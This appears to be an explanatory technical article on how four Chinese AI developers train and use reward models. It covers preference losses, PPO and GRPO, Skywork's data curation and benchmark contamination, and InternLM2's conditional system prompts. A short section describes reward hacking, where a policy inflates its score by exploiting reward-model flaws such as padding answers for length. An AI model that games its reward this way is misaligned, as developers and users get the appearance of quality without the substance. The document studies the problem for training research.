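# Reward modelling at Chinese AI developers: Qwen, DeepSeek, InternLM and Skywork

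## Reward models and the four developers

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Its developer then usually trains it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and after that by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model is a second trained model that supplies the score in place of human judgements, which would be too expensive to collect for every answer.

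Four Chinese developers have published enough about how they produce this number to allow a comparison: Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek, Shanghai AI Laboratory (which makes the InternLM models) and Skywork.

### From prompt to update

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) divides the process into a language model that produces outputs, a reward model that evaluates them, and a learning strategy that uses the evaluations to update the language model.

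Suppose a prompt asks the model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The model in training, called the policy because it is a rule for choosing answers, produces several different explanations, since its choice of words is partly random. Each explanation gets a score. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, so that explanations like the high-scoring ones become more probable and the rest less so. The process repeats with the next prompt. One of the training runs in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model, had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question. The run therefore produced more than five million answers, far too many for people to read.

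The reward model gives the policy a score without an explanation, so the score has to reflect everything the developer cares about, such as accuracy, tone or safety.

### Learning a score from comparisons

No simple program can check whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old. For prompts like this, developers usually collect comparisons: an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which yields a preference pair. The reward model has to turn many such pairs into a score for any single answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

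P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss on one pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

If the reward model gives 3 to the answer the annotator preferred and 2 to the other, the difference is 1, the probability assigned to the annotator's choice is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, the probability is 0.269 and the loss is 1.313. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is about 2.7 times as large for the wrongly ordered pair.

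The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change it, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The loss also does not reflect how much better the winning answer was. A pair in which one answer is slightly clearer counts the same as a pair in which one answer is useless.

This kind of reward model is typically a language model with a different last layer. In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) started from their fine-tuned chat model and replaced the output layer, which gives a value for every word in the vocabulary, with one that gives a single number. They added a special token to the end of each answer and took the model's output at that token as the score.

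### What PPO and GRPO do with the score

A reward of 3 is high if the policy usually gets 1 on that prompt and low if it usually gets 5, so the algorithm needs an estimate of the expected reward. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a separate model, the critic, provides this estimate, and training makes answers that score above it more probable. PPO also clips each update to limit how far the policy can move in one step, and developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy. This takes a lot of computing resources. Cai and colleagues ran four models of equal size side by side (policy, critic, reference and reward model) and trained the first two.

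GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, does without the critic. It keeps the clipping and the penalty, but compares each answer with the other answers sampled for the same prompt. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers to a mathematics question is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. A question is therefore useful only while the policy gets it right some, but not all, of the time.

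Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A trained reward model can easily produce such small differences, though a right-or-wrong check never does. GRPO then gives a difference that may be only noise the same weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

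GRPO needs one score per answer, which can come from any source. DeepSeek used it with rules on reasoning questions and with reward models on general ones, so Wu's description of GRPO as avoiding PPO's reward model as well as its critic seems too broad.

### Kinds of reward

A scalar reward model, like Cai and colleagues' model, outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes a judgement in ordinary language, such as "The score of this response is 3 out of 5", and the training code extracts the score from the text. This takes more computation per answer than a scalar model does, but the model can reason about the answer before scoring it, and developers can read what it wrote.

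A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program. For mathematics, the prompt requires the final answer in a set format, and the program can compare it with the known solution. For code, the program can compile the submission and run test cases. This method needs no preference pairs, but it only works for tasks whose results a program can check.

A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. Some verifiers are rule-based rewards, such as a program that compares a final number with the known solution. Others are language models that read an answer next to the reference and decide whether the two agree, without applying a fixed rule. Some rule-based rewards don't check correctness at all. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* also rewarded the policy for putting its reasoning between designated tags and for the share of words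 in the target language.

Any of these rewards can apply to a whole answer or to its parts. A reward model that scores each step of a solution is called a process reward model.

Wu describes a trade-off between using a trained reward model and doing without one. Developers can reuse a trained model across many tasks, but it needs costly preference data and is easier to exploit. Rewards without a trained model are simpler and usually more stable, but are tied to one kind of task. Developers mostly use both. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training that uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and a generative reward model guided by rubrics, or written lists of criteria, for other tasks.

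### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the reward, without improving in the way the developer intended. Suppose annotators mostly preferred the longer of two answers because longer answers tended to be more complete. A reward model trained on those pairs may end up scoring length itself, and the policy then earns more reward by padding its answers without adding content. DeepSeek's team tried to prevent this by keeping the preferred and rejected answers in its training pairs at comparable lengths.

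Better labels alone are unlikely to solve the problem. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training for high scores will produce both kinds. Cai and colleagues consider this risk greatest with more powerful policies, and DeepSeek cited reward hacking as a reason for using rules to score R1's reasoning.

Researchers test a reward model on pairs of answers that it did not see in training, where the better answer is known, and count how often it gives the better answer the higher score. Guessing would succeed half the time. Public test sets such as RewardBench use this method, but high accuracy on them does not guarantee that a policy trained on the model's scores will improve.

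### The four developers

Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba, the Hangzhou e-commerce group. Most Qwen models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, counted 942.1 million cumulative downloads of Qwen models by March 2026 and found that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025.

Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. It announced Qwen4-Max in a blog post on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights, though it promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the closed release as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. However, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, lists the January 2026 version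 of Qwen3-Max as closed too, so the change seems less abrupt.

Missing reports hinder a study of reward modelling more than missing weights do. Between 2023 and 2025, the Qwen team published technical reports on four generations of its general models, plus separate papers on mathematical models and process reward models. Since then, it appears to have published less about its general models. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites a blog post for Qwen3.5, and *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) cites the 2025 Qwen3 report for Qwen3.7-Plus. Han, Yang and colleagues did publish a full report on a multimodal model, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, in April 2026. The published evidence on how Alibaba rewards its general text models therefore mostly covers models up to Qwen3, and may or may not apply to Qwen4-Max.

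DeepSeek, also in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It has released the weights of both R1 and V4. Its R1 report is fairly detailed about rewards, giving formulas and the size of each training set (66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and 106,000 labelled prompts for safety). DeepSeek published a separate paper on generative reward models, known as DeepSeek-GRM, in 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* gives much less detail about its generative reward model. It mentions a "minimal" set of human annotations but not how many. A report on a smaller successor, V4.1-Flash, followed in September 2026.

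Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the InternLM2 report with the company SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University. The laboratory released its chat models from before and after reinforcement learning, which lets outsiders measure what the reward changed. It also released the 7B reward model (B stands for billion parameters) along with 1.8B and 20B versions, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes. The InternLM2 report does not list the preference data, up to 2.4 million pairs, among the releases. POLAR, a reward model with its own pretraining stage, and a line of scientific models followed in 2025. *Intern-S1* (2025) introduced a reward framework named Mixture-of-Rewards, and *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) increased the model size to a trillion parameters.

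Skywork is the AI brand of Kunlun Tech, a Beijing internet company. Unlike Qwen and DeepSeek, it is best known for its reward models, which other developers can download and use to train their own policies. The first series, Skywork-Reward, consists of scalar models trained with a Bradley–Terry loss. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports that they were built from two existing chat models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, using 80,000 curated public preference pairs. Outsiders can therefore inspect much more of what went into these reward models than into Qwen's or DeepSeek's. A second series, Skywork-Reward-V2, followed in 2025.

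The main reports and papers are these:

| Year | Qwen | DeepSeek | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Qwen (September) | | | |
| 2024 | Qwen2 (July); Qwen2.5-Math (September); Qwen2.5 (December) | | InternLM2 (March) | Skywork-Reward (October) |
| 2025 | The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models (January); Qwen3 (May) | DeepSeek-R1 (January); DeepSeek-GRM (April) | POLAR (July); Intern-S1 (August) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (July) |
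| 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni (April) | DeepSeek-V4 (June); DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September) | Intern-S1-Pro (March) | |

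## How Skywork selects its preference data

Skywork has kept the usual architecture and training loss for its reward models and concentrated on selecting preference pairs. Its researchers filtered public datasets to get the 80,000 pairs for the first series. For the second, they sorted through 40 million pairs with the help of human annotators and other language models.

### Choosing 80,000 pairs

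*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) started from seven public datasets with about 378,000 preference pairs in total. Four of these datasets belong to the Magpie family, which is fully synthetic. A chat model received only the text that normally comes before a user's question and generated a plausible question. ArmoRM, an earlier public reward model, scored five generated answers to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected ones.

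The other three datasets are smaller. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of answers. In OffsetBias, the rejected answer reads well but contains a specific error, which should discourage a reward model from relying on surface features such as length. WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, contains both refusals and compliant answers to harmful and harmless prompts.

Magpie made up about 93% of the pairs, so most of the pairs removed came from it. Liu and colleagues gave each pair the average of its two ArmoRM scores, then kept the top 30% in mathematics, the top 30% in coding and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often scored answers from the small Llama 3 8B model above answers from 70B models. The researchers attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM, so before ranking the pairs they subtracted 0.1 from the 8B model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older 70B model. After that, only 42 of the 8B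 model's 98,000 pairs were selected. The selection therefore depends partly on the researchers' own view of which models write better answers, and they do not claim that their rule is optimal.

For WildGuardMix, Skywork preferred refusals on harmful prompts and compliance on harmless ones. An early version of its reward model already handled the ordinary prompts well, so Skywork kept only the adversarial ones, which are written to mislead a model about whether a request is harmful. Training on all of these reduced general accuracy more than it improved safety. Skywork then kept only the adversarial pairs that the earlier model ranked correctly, which improved safety with little loss of general accuracy. This rule removes mislabelled pairs, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs that were too hard for the earlier model.

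| Source | Pairs kept | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |
| Total | 81,973 | |

Only 17% of the labels come from people, and nearly three-quarters come from another reward model. Half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems.

### Small and filtered against large and mixed

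Liu and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets and compared their average scores on RewardBench to measure the effect of the selection. One of these datasets, Preference 700K, is an earlier public mixture from eight sources.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's sources, unfiltered (378,000 pairs) | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's sources, filtered (about 80,000 pairs) | 92.5 | 93.8 |

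Liu and colleagues read this as evidence that quality matters more than quantity, although most of the gain came from the choice of sources, which added 4.9 points for the 8B model and 4.5 for the 27B model. Filtering added 0.7 and 1.2 points, but it also cut the number of pairs to about a fifth without lowering average accuracy, so training takes much less compute.

The improvement was also uneven. The 8B model's score on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with deliberately difficult comparisons, rose from 67.3 with Preference 700K to 87.3 with the filtered set, but its score on ordinary chat fell from 98.0 to 95.8. The OffsetBias pairs probably helped with Chat Hard, since they train a model to reject answers that only look good.

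After the release, the team filtered the data again using several language models. Training on a subset of 66,000 pairs brought the 27B model's RewardBench score to 96.3, and adding 20,000 pairs from the discarded Magpie data brought it to 96.8. The team did not release these models because they could not tell whether the higher scores reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

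### Eight loss functions

The same report compares eight ways of training the 27B model on the filtered pairs. In the table, d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and p = σ(d), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. T, γ, m and t are settings that the developer chooses.

| Loss | Formula | RewardBench average | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −log p | 93.8 | 95.8 |
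| Bradley–Terry with temperature | −log σ(d/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Focal | −(1 − p)^γ log p | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Focal with penalty (from InternLM2) | −(1 − 2·max(p − 0.5, 0))^γ log p | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Tempered log | −(p^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t), with t < 0 | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| Margin mean squared error | (d − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| Cross-entropy | −log σ(r_better) − log(1 − σ(r_worse)) | 87.6 | 74.9 |

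The two focal losses give less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly with confidence. Hinge loss is zero once the difference between the chosen and rejected scores reaches the margin m. Margin mean squared error also penalises differences larger than m. If m is 1 and the difference is 3, the hinge loss is 0, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.049 and the margin error is 4, so training on the margin error would reduce the difference even though the scores are already in the correct order.

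Cross-entropy is the only loss in the table that doesn't use the difference between the two answers' scores. It pushes the scores of all preferred answers above zero and those of all rejected answers below zero, although the rejected answer to one prompt may be better than the preferred answer to another. This may explain why its Chat score collapsed. It had the best safety score (94.0), perhaps because a refusal is often right or wrong regardless of the alternative.

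The plain Bradley–Terry loss scored best overall, but the top five losses scored within half a point of each other, and the report gives one score for each. The results therefore don't establish that Bradley–Terry is better than focal loss, though they suggest that Skywork had little to gain from a more complicated loss.

### Test prompts in the training data

While Liu and colleagues were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra, the Magpie dataset generated with Llama 3.1 405B, might overlap with RewardBench's test prompts. The team's script, which searched for identical runs of 7 to 13 words, flagged 5,402 training prompts in Skywork's data that matched 673 test prompts. Nobody established the cause, but the RewardBench team suspected that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on the test prompts. If so, the model could have reproduced some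 of them when Magpie's creators used it to generate questions.

Skywork removed 4,957 Magpie Ultra pairs from its dataset and released the remaining 77,000 or so as version 0.2. The script still flagged 445 prompts in that version, spread across the other sources, but the researchers thought these were probably harmless. The script also flagged 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K, a dataset many other developers had used.

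Removing leaked test material raised the 8B model's average from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. This is unexpected, because leaked material should inflate scores. The 27B model gained 0.3 points on Chat and lost 1.5 on Chat Hard, so Liu and colleagues' statement that every category except Chat improved is true only of the 8B model. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference.

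They suggest that the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. This is possible, because the overlap was in the prompts, while the labels came from ArmoRM. However, the data was not the only change, since the retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop. In Skywork's later test on seven benchmarks, the cleaned data lowered the 8B model's average by one point and raised the 27B model's by 0.7. The leak probably did not inflate the original scores much, but the benefit of removing it is uncertain.

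### Forty million pairs

Skywork (2025) reported in a press release that its first series was downloaded more than 750,000 times in nine months. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. They also found that adding more public data indiscriminately did not help. A reward model trained on all the popular public preference datasets together averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

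The Skywork team responded by collecting as many pairs as they could and then checking the labels. SynPref-40M has 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text by language models, and over 95% are in English (about 2.5% are in Chinese). Before training, the team this time removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with any benchmark prompt. They set aside the pairs with original human labels for a first stage involving annotators, which used fewer than a million pairs, and left the rest for automatic filtering.

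Language models first wrote a short brief for each preference pair, giving the type of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is, what a user would want from the answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. People who checked 500 briefs agreed with the objectivity label 87.4% of the time and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5.

Annotators then worked through pairs from the 80,000-pair v0.2 dataset, which served as the seed. They had to check factual claims with a search engine, and they had a language model run code. They could consult chat models such as GPT-4o but had to decide for themselves. They discarded a pair if they could not decide which answer was better. The human-verified pairs formed a "gold" set for checking the reward model, and the model-labelled pairs formed a "silver" set for training it.

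The team had fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. The paper does not give the exact size of the gold set, only an upper limit of 500,000 pairs for full human verification.

**Finding similar examples.** The first stage repeated the following steps eight times:

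1. The researchers train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the silver set and keep the version that is most accurate on the gold set.
2. They run this model on the gold pairs. For each one, they take k similar pairs from the unchecked pool, comparing both the prompts and the briefs. If p is the probability that the model gives to the human choice, k is 8 when p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up.
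3. For each new pair, they look up similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them, with their human labels, into the instructions for a group of language models.
4. The language models judge the new pair, with the two answers in random order. The researchers combine repeated judgements from each model and then combine the results across models. The pair joins the silver set.

A gold pair that the reward model gets wrong therefore brings in eight similar pairs. A pair it gets right with p = 0.6 brings in four, and one it gets right with p = 0.95 brings in one. This concentrates labelling on the model's weaknesses, whereas the 2024 filter for safety data kept only pairs the model already got right.

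The second stage applied a consistency filter, without annotators, to the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The researchers used two reward models: the best one from the first stage and a "gold" model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair kept its original label if the gold model agreed with it and either the best model or the group of language models did too. To save money, the researchers ran the language models only where the best model disagreed with the label. Agreement required little confidence, since a probability of 0.51 was enough.

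About 26 million pairs remained. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the two reward models' decisions to keep a label and 92% of their decisions to reverse one. This filter was clearly better than the two Skywork reward models from 2024, which reached 71% and 60% when used together for the same task.

A preference label has only two possible values, so swapping the preferred and rejected answers corrects a wrong label. Seven of the eight models in the series use only the 26 million pairs that the filter kept. The eighth, an experimental model with "40M" in its name, also uses swapped pairs from the 14 million that the filter discarded. It averaged 88.6 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the otherwise similar 8B model.

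The 92% agreement on reversed labels suggests that most of the swaps were right. But a pair can also fail the filter because its two answers are almost equally good or because the reward models are wrong. Swapping the labels then adds noise or a new error. Liu and colleagues describe the benefit as purely empirical and say they lacked the budget to examine the rejected pairs properly.

### How much did people contribute?

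Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the first round to measure the contributions of humans and language models separately. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Human filtering improved it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

A further experiment varied the help that annotators received. The reward model initially scored 71.0. Its score rose to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had the briefs, and to 74.2 under the full procedure with search engines and chat models. Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on those subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may not be real.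 Most of the human contribution seems to come from annotators' use of tools, many of which are language models.

The longest comparison covered all eight rounds on an earlier version of the data. With human guidance, the reward model finished at 79.0 on the filtered pairs and 83.0 when the researchers added swapped pairs. When only language models and the best reward model did the filtering, the corresponding scores were 74.2 and 74.5. Liu and colleagues describe the second setup as having no human annotation, but they had chosen the best reward model by its accuracy on human labels, so a setup with no human input might have done worse.

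Skywork also combined all of its labelling models into a single judge, which averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about as much as the best reward model without swapped pairs. This result is hard to reconcile with such a small contribution from language models, because judges this accurate should be able to correct many bad labels without help. But the combined judge may have been stronger than the group of models in the ablations. The March 2026 version of the paper lists labellers such as GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out after Skywork released the reward models in July 2025.

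### What remains unchecked

Outsiders can't reproduce this work because Skywork has not released SynPref-40M, even though its paper says the sources permit redistribution. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, an outside critique, contrasts the unreleased data with the open 80,000-pair dataset and says that such large gains on all seven benchmarks "sound too good to be true".

There is some evidence that leaked test data is not the explanation. The team repeated its search for overlaps, this time counting runs as short as five words and checking answers as well as prompts, and found no further contamination. It also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B policies. The policy trained with the new 8B reward model averaged 52.3 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 49.0 for the one trained with the older 27B model and 40.0 before reinforcement learning. Leaked reward-model tests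 would not obviously produce better policies. But Skywork ran these experiments itself, on prompts from its own pool, and language models grade the answers in such chat benchmarks.

Skywork appears to have released no new reward model or preference dataset in 2026, though the 2025 work appeared that year at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Skywork's other reward model of 2025, which is for images and text.

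Even if the data were public, the filter would still miss any preference that the annotators and language models share, because it finds errors by looking for disagreement. Suppose the annotators and language models both favour confident answers over ones that admit uncertainty. The briefs would then tend to call for confidence, the annotators would confirm the labels, and the language models would copy them. Both reward models would learn the same preference and pass every pair that fits it. A human check would also miss the problem if the checkers shared the preference. This is a real possibility because there were fewer than 20 annotators, and they followed model-written guidelines and often consulted the same kinds of model that labelled the rest of the data.

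Annotators also gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences. They doubt that a single reward model can represent everyone's preferences. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, their reward models tended to pick up on irrelevant features such as text formatting. Writing out the intended preference for each pair improved the language models' labels and offered a way to avoid such conflicts, but the researchers did not pursue this further.

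## One reward model for conflicting preferences in InternLM2

Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a single reward model for InternLM2 on every kind of preference and gave it a short instruction naming the kind to apply. It did this before Skywork considered the similar idea of writing out the intended preference for each pair. The lab described InternLM2 in a technical report in March 2024.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness disagree

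Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. An annotator judging helpfulness will prefer an answer with working instructions, while one judging harmlessness will prefer an answer that declines and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. The two annotators give the same pair of answers opposite labels, though both are right by their own standard.

A Bradley–Terry reward model has no way to satisfy both. If a share q of the labels favours answer A, the average loss on the pair is

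−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), where p = σ(r_A − r_B)

This is lowest when p = q. If the labels are evenly split, the best p is 0.5, so the instructions and the refusal get equal scores. With a 70:30 split, the majority's answer scores 0.85 higher. The scores then reflect how common each standard was in the data, and the model applies neither properly.

A reward model trained mostly on one standard can prefer the worse answer when judged by the other. Cai and colleagues tested UltraRM, an earlier 13B reward model, on preference data from Anthropic. It picked the better answer in 75.0% of the helpfulness pairs but 37.0% of the harmlessness pairs, well below chance. The conflict also appears among stronger models. *RMB* (2024), which introduced a test set for reward models, found that among the ten best models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness.

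For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had dealt with this by training two reward models. Its annotators judged helpfulness and safety under different guidelines, and each model learned mainly from one of the two sets of labels. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Specialisation therefore helped much more with helpfulness than with safety, although the helpfulness model had also seen some safety data.

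*Safe RLHF* (2023) likewise trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate "cost" model for harm. Cai and colleagues objected to the extra compute this approach requires. Their PPO setup already had four models of equal size, and each additional reward model would have slowed training further.

### A system prompt for the reward model

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before a conversation to instruct a language model. InternLM2's reward model started from the fine-tuned chat model, which could already follow such instructions. Cai and colleagues put a different system prompt before the training pairs from each field, so the score depends on the system prompt as well as the user's query and the answer. The same answer can therefore score high under one system prompt and low under another.

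During reinforcement learning, the query about the neighbour's network would go through these steps:

1. The policy receives the query without the special system prompt and writes an answer, say a set of instructions.
2. The training code adds the system prompt for the query's domain, in this case harmlessness, in front of the query and the answer.
3. The reward model reads all three and gives the answer a low score, perhaps −2. Under a helpfulness prompt, it might have given the same answer +2.
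4. PPO uses the score to make such answers less likely.

The policy, the critic and the frozen reference model do not receive the added prompt. The policy has to learn from the query alone which kind of answer earns reward, and the critic has to predict the reward without being given the standard the reward model will apply. This can work because the domain is usually clear from the query.

The design leaves the conflict to be resolved by the rule that assigns the prompts rather than by the reward model. Someone still has to decide whether the network query falls under helpfulness or harmlessness, and that decision largely determines what the policy learns to do. Cai and colleagues do not explain how they assigned queries to domains, or how they treated a query that belongs to two, such as a request for a program that steals passwords, which is both a coding task and a harmful request.

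### Hard pairs and bounded scores

The training set had up to 2.4 million preference pairs, covering dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarisation, coding, mathematics and formatted output. According to InternLM's model card for the released reward models, the data was in English and Chinese and was labelled by both people and AI. The card does not give the number of labels from each source.

In such a mixture, some pairs are much easier than others. Cai and colleagues worried that the model would overfit to the many easy ones, so they changed the loss. If P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct choice, the focal ranking loss is

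L = −(1 − 2·max(0, P − 0.5))^γ log P

with γ = 2. The factor in front of the logarithm equals 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly, which leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Above P = 0.5 the factor shrinks towards zero. At P = 0.9, for instance, it is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and multiplying this by −log 0.9 = 0.105 gives a loss of about 0.004.

| P | Bradley–Terry loss | Focal ranking loss | Bradley–Terry gradient | Focal gradient |
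|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.327 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A thousand pairs at P = 0.9 add the same total loss as 115 pairs at P = 0.4 under Bradley–Terry, but the same as only five such pairs under the focal loss.

The last two columns give the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference, which determines how strongly a pair pushes its two scores apart. They come from differentiating the whole formula, including the factor. The focal gradient is slightly larger at P = 0.6 than at P = 0.4, and it exceeds the Bradley–Terry gradient from P = 0.5 up to about 0.7. So besides reducing the weight of easy pairs, the loss pushes hard on pairs that the model has only just ranked correctly.

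It is unclear whether this improves the reward model, because Cai and colleagues do not compare the two losses. In Skywork's later comparison, the plain Bradley–Terry loss scored 0.4 points higher on RewardBench. That result may not apply to InternLM2, because Skywork had already filtered its data, and InternLM2's larger and more varied set may have contained more easy pairs.

A second term in the loss keeps each score x between −5 and 5:

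penalty = −(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x))

Cai and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.02 before adding it to the ranking loss. The weighted penalty has little effect over most of the range, rising by only 0.02 as a score moves from 0 to 4, but it grows without limit as the score approaches either end. Without the penalty, two training runs could produce equally accurate models whose scores lie in very different ranges. The team planned to update the reward model repeatedly, and fixing the range meant they could do so without retuning PPO each time.

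### Do the system prompts help?

Cai and colleagues trained one 7B reward model with the system prompts and one without, on the same mixture of data. They then compared the two models' accuracy on six public test sets:

| Test set | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful (base) | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.84 |
| Anthropic, helpful (online) | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.53 |
| Anthropic, harmless (base) | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.71 |
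| OpenAI summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.12 |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit replies) | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.52 |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.07 |

The prompts helped on every set, but they helped least on harmlessness, the preference Cai and colleagues had used to motivate the design. Even without prompts, the model got 72.5% of the harmlessness pairs right, so the mixed data had not caused the reversal seen in UltraRM. The prompts probably added little because a question about making a weapon, for example, already shows that harmlessness matters.

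The large gains came on summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics. Annotators reward different things in these fields. For example, a good summary is short, while a popular Reddit reply may be funny or personal. The prompts may mainly help the model switch between these standards. Cai and colleagues give one score per condition, so the gain of 0.71 points may be noise, though the gains of five to seven points are unlikely to be.

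The InternLM2 Technical Report does not compare the conditional model with separate reward models trained on the same pairs. Its experiment supports using system prompts when a single model has to learn from mixed data, but it does not show that one model performs as well as several specialised ones, which would be needed to justify replacing them to save computation.

InternLM's public scores do not settle this either, because the laboratory left out the conditional system prompts to keep the comparison with other reward models fair. Without them, the 1.8B version scored 80.6 on RewardBench, the 7B version 86.6 and the 20B version 89.5. The card's example code for scoring an answer also omits them, so someone who follows it uses the model without its distinguishing feature. The training method is public in the fine-tuning tool XTuner, whose Chinese-language introduction, *Reward Model 介绍*,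 states that the tool produced the released models.

### Later tests of conditional reward models

If every training pair carries the prompt for its own field, the reward model may not learn to separate the standard from the topic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) studied this problem in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, using Anthropic's data. The original labels judge helpfulness only on ordinary requests and harmlessness only on requests meant to provoke harm, so they used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations. They trained small networks on text representations from Llama 3 8B, with the objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) as an additional input.

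When the objective matched the type of request in every training pair, the basic network was right on 64.1% of new matched pairs but only 54.9% of mismatched ones. When half of the training pairs were mismatched, the figures were 60.9% and 60.0%. Giving each objective its own output layer raised accuracy on matched pairs to 67.9% but did not help with mismatched pairs (53.8%) unless the training data included some of them.

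InternLM2's reward model is much larger and takes its condition as text, so these numbers do not apply to it directly. The weakness would also matter little as long as each query in reinforcement learning got the same kind of prompt as similar queries got in training. It would matter for queries such as the request for a password-stealing program, which would get the coding prompt even though the model had rarely or never been trained on such requests with that prompt. Separate reward models would have the same problem if each were trained only on its own kind of query.

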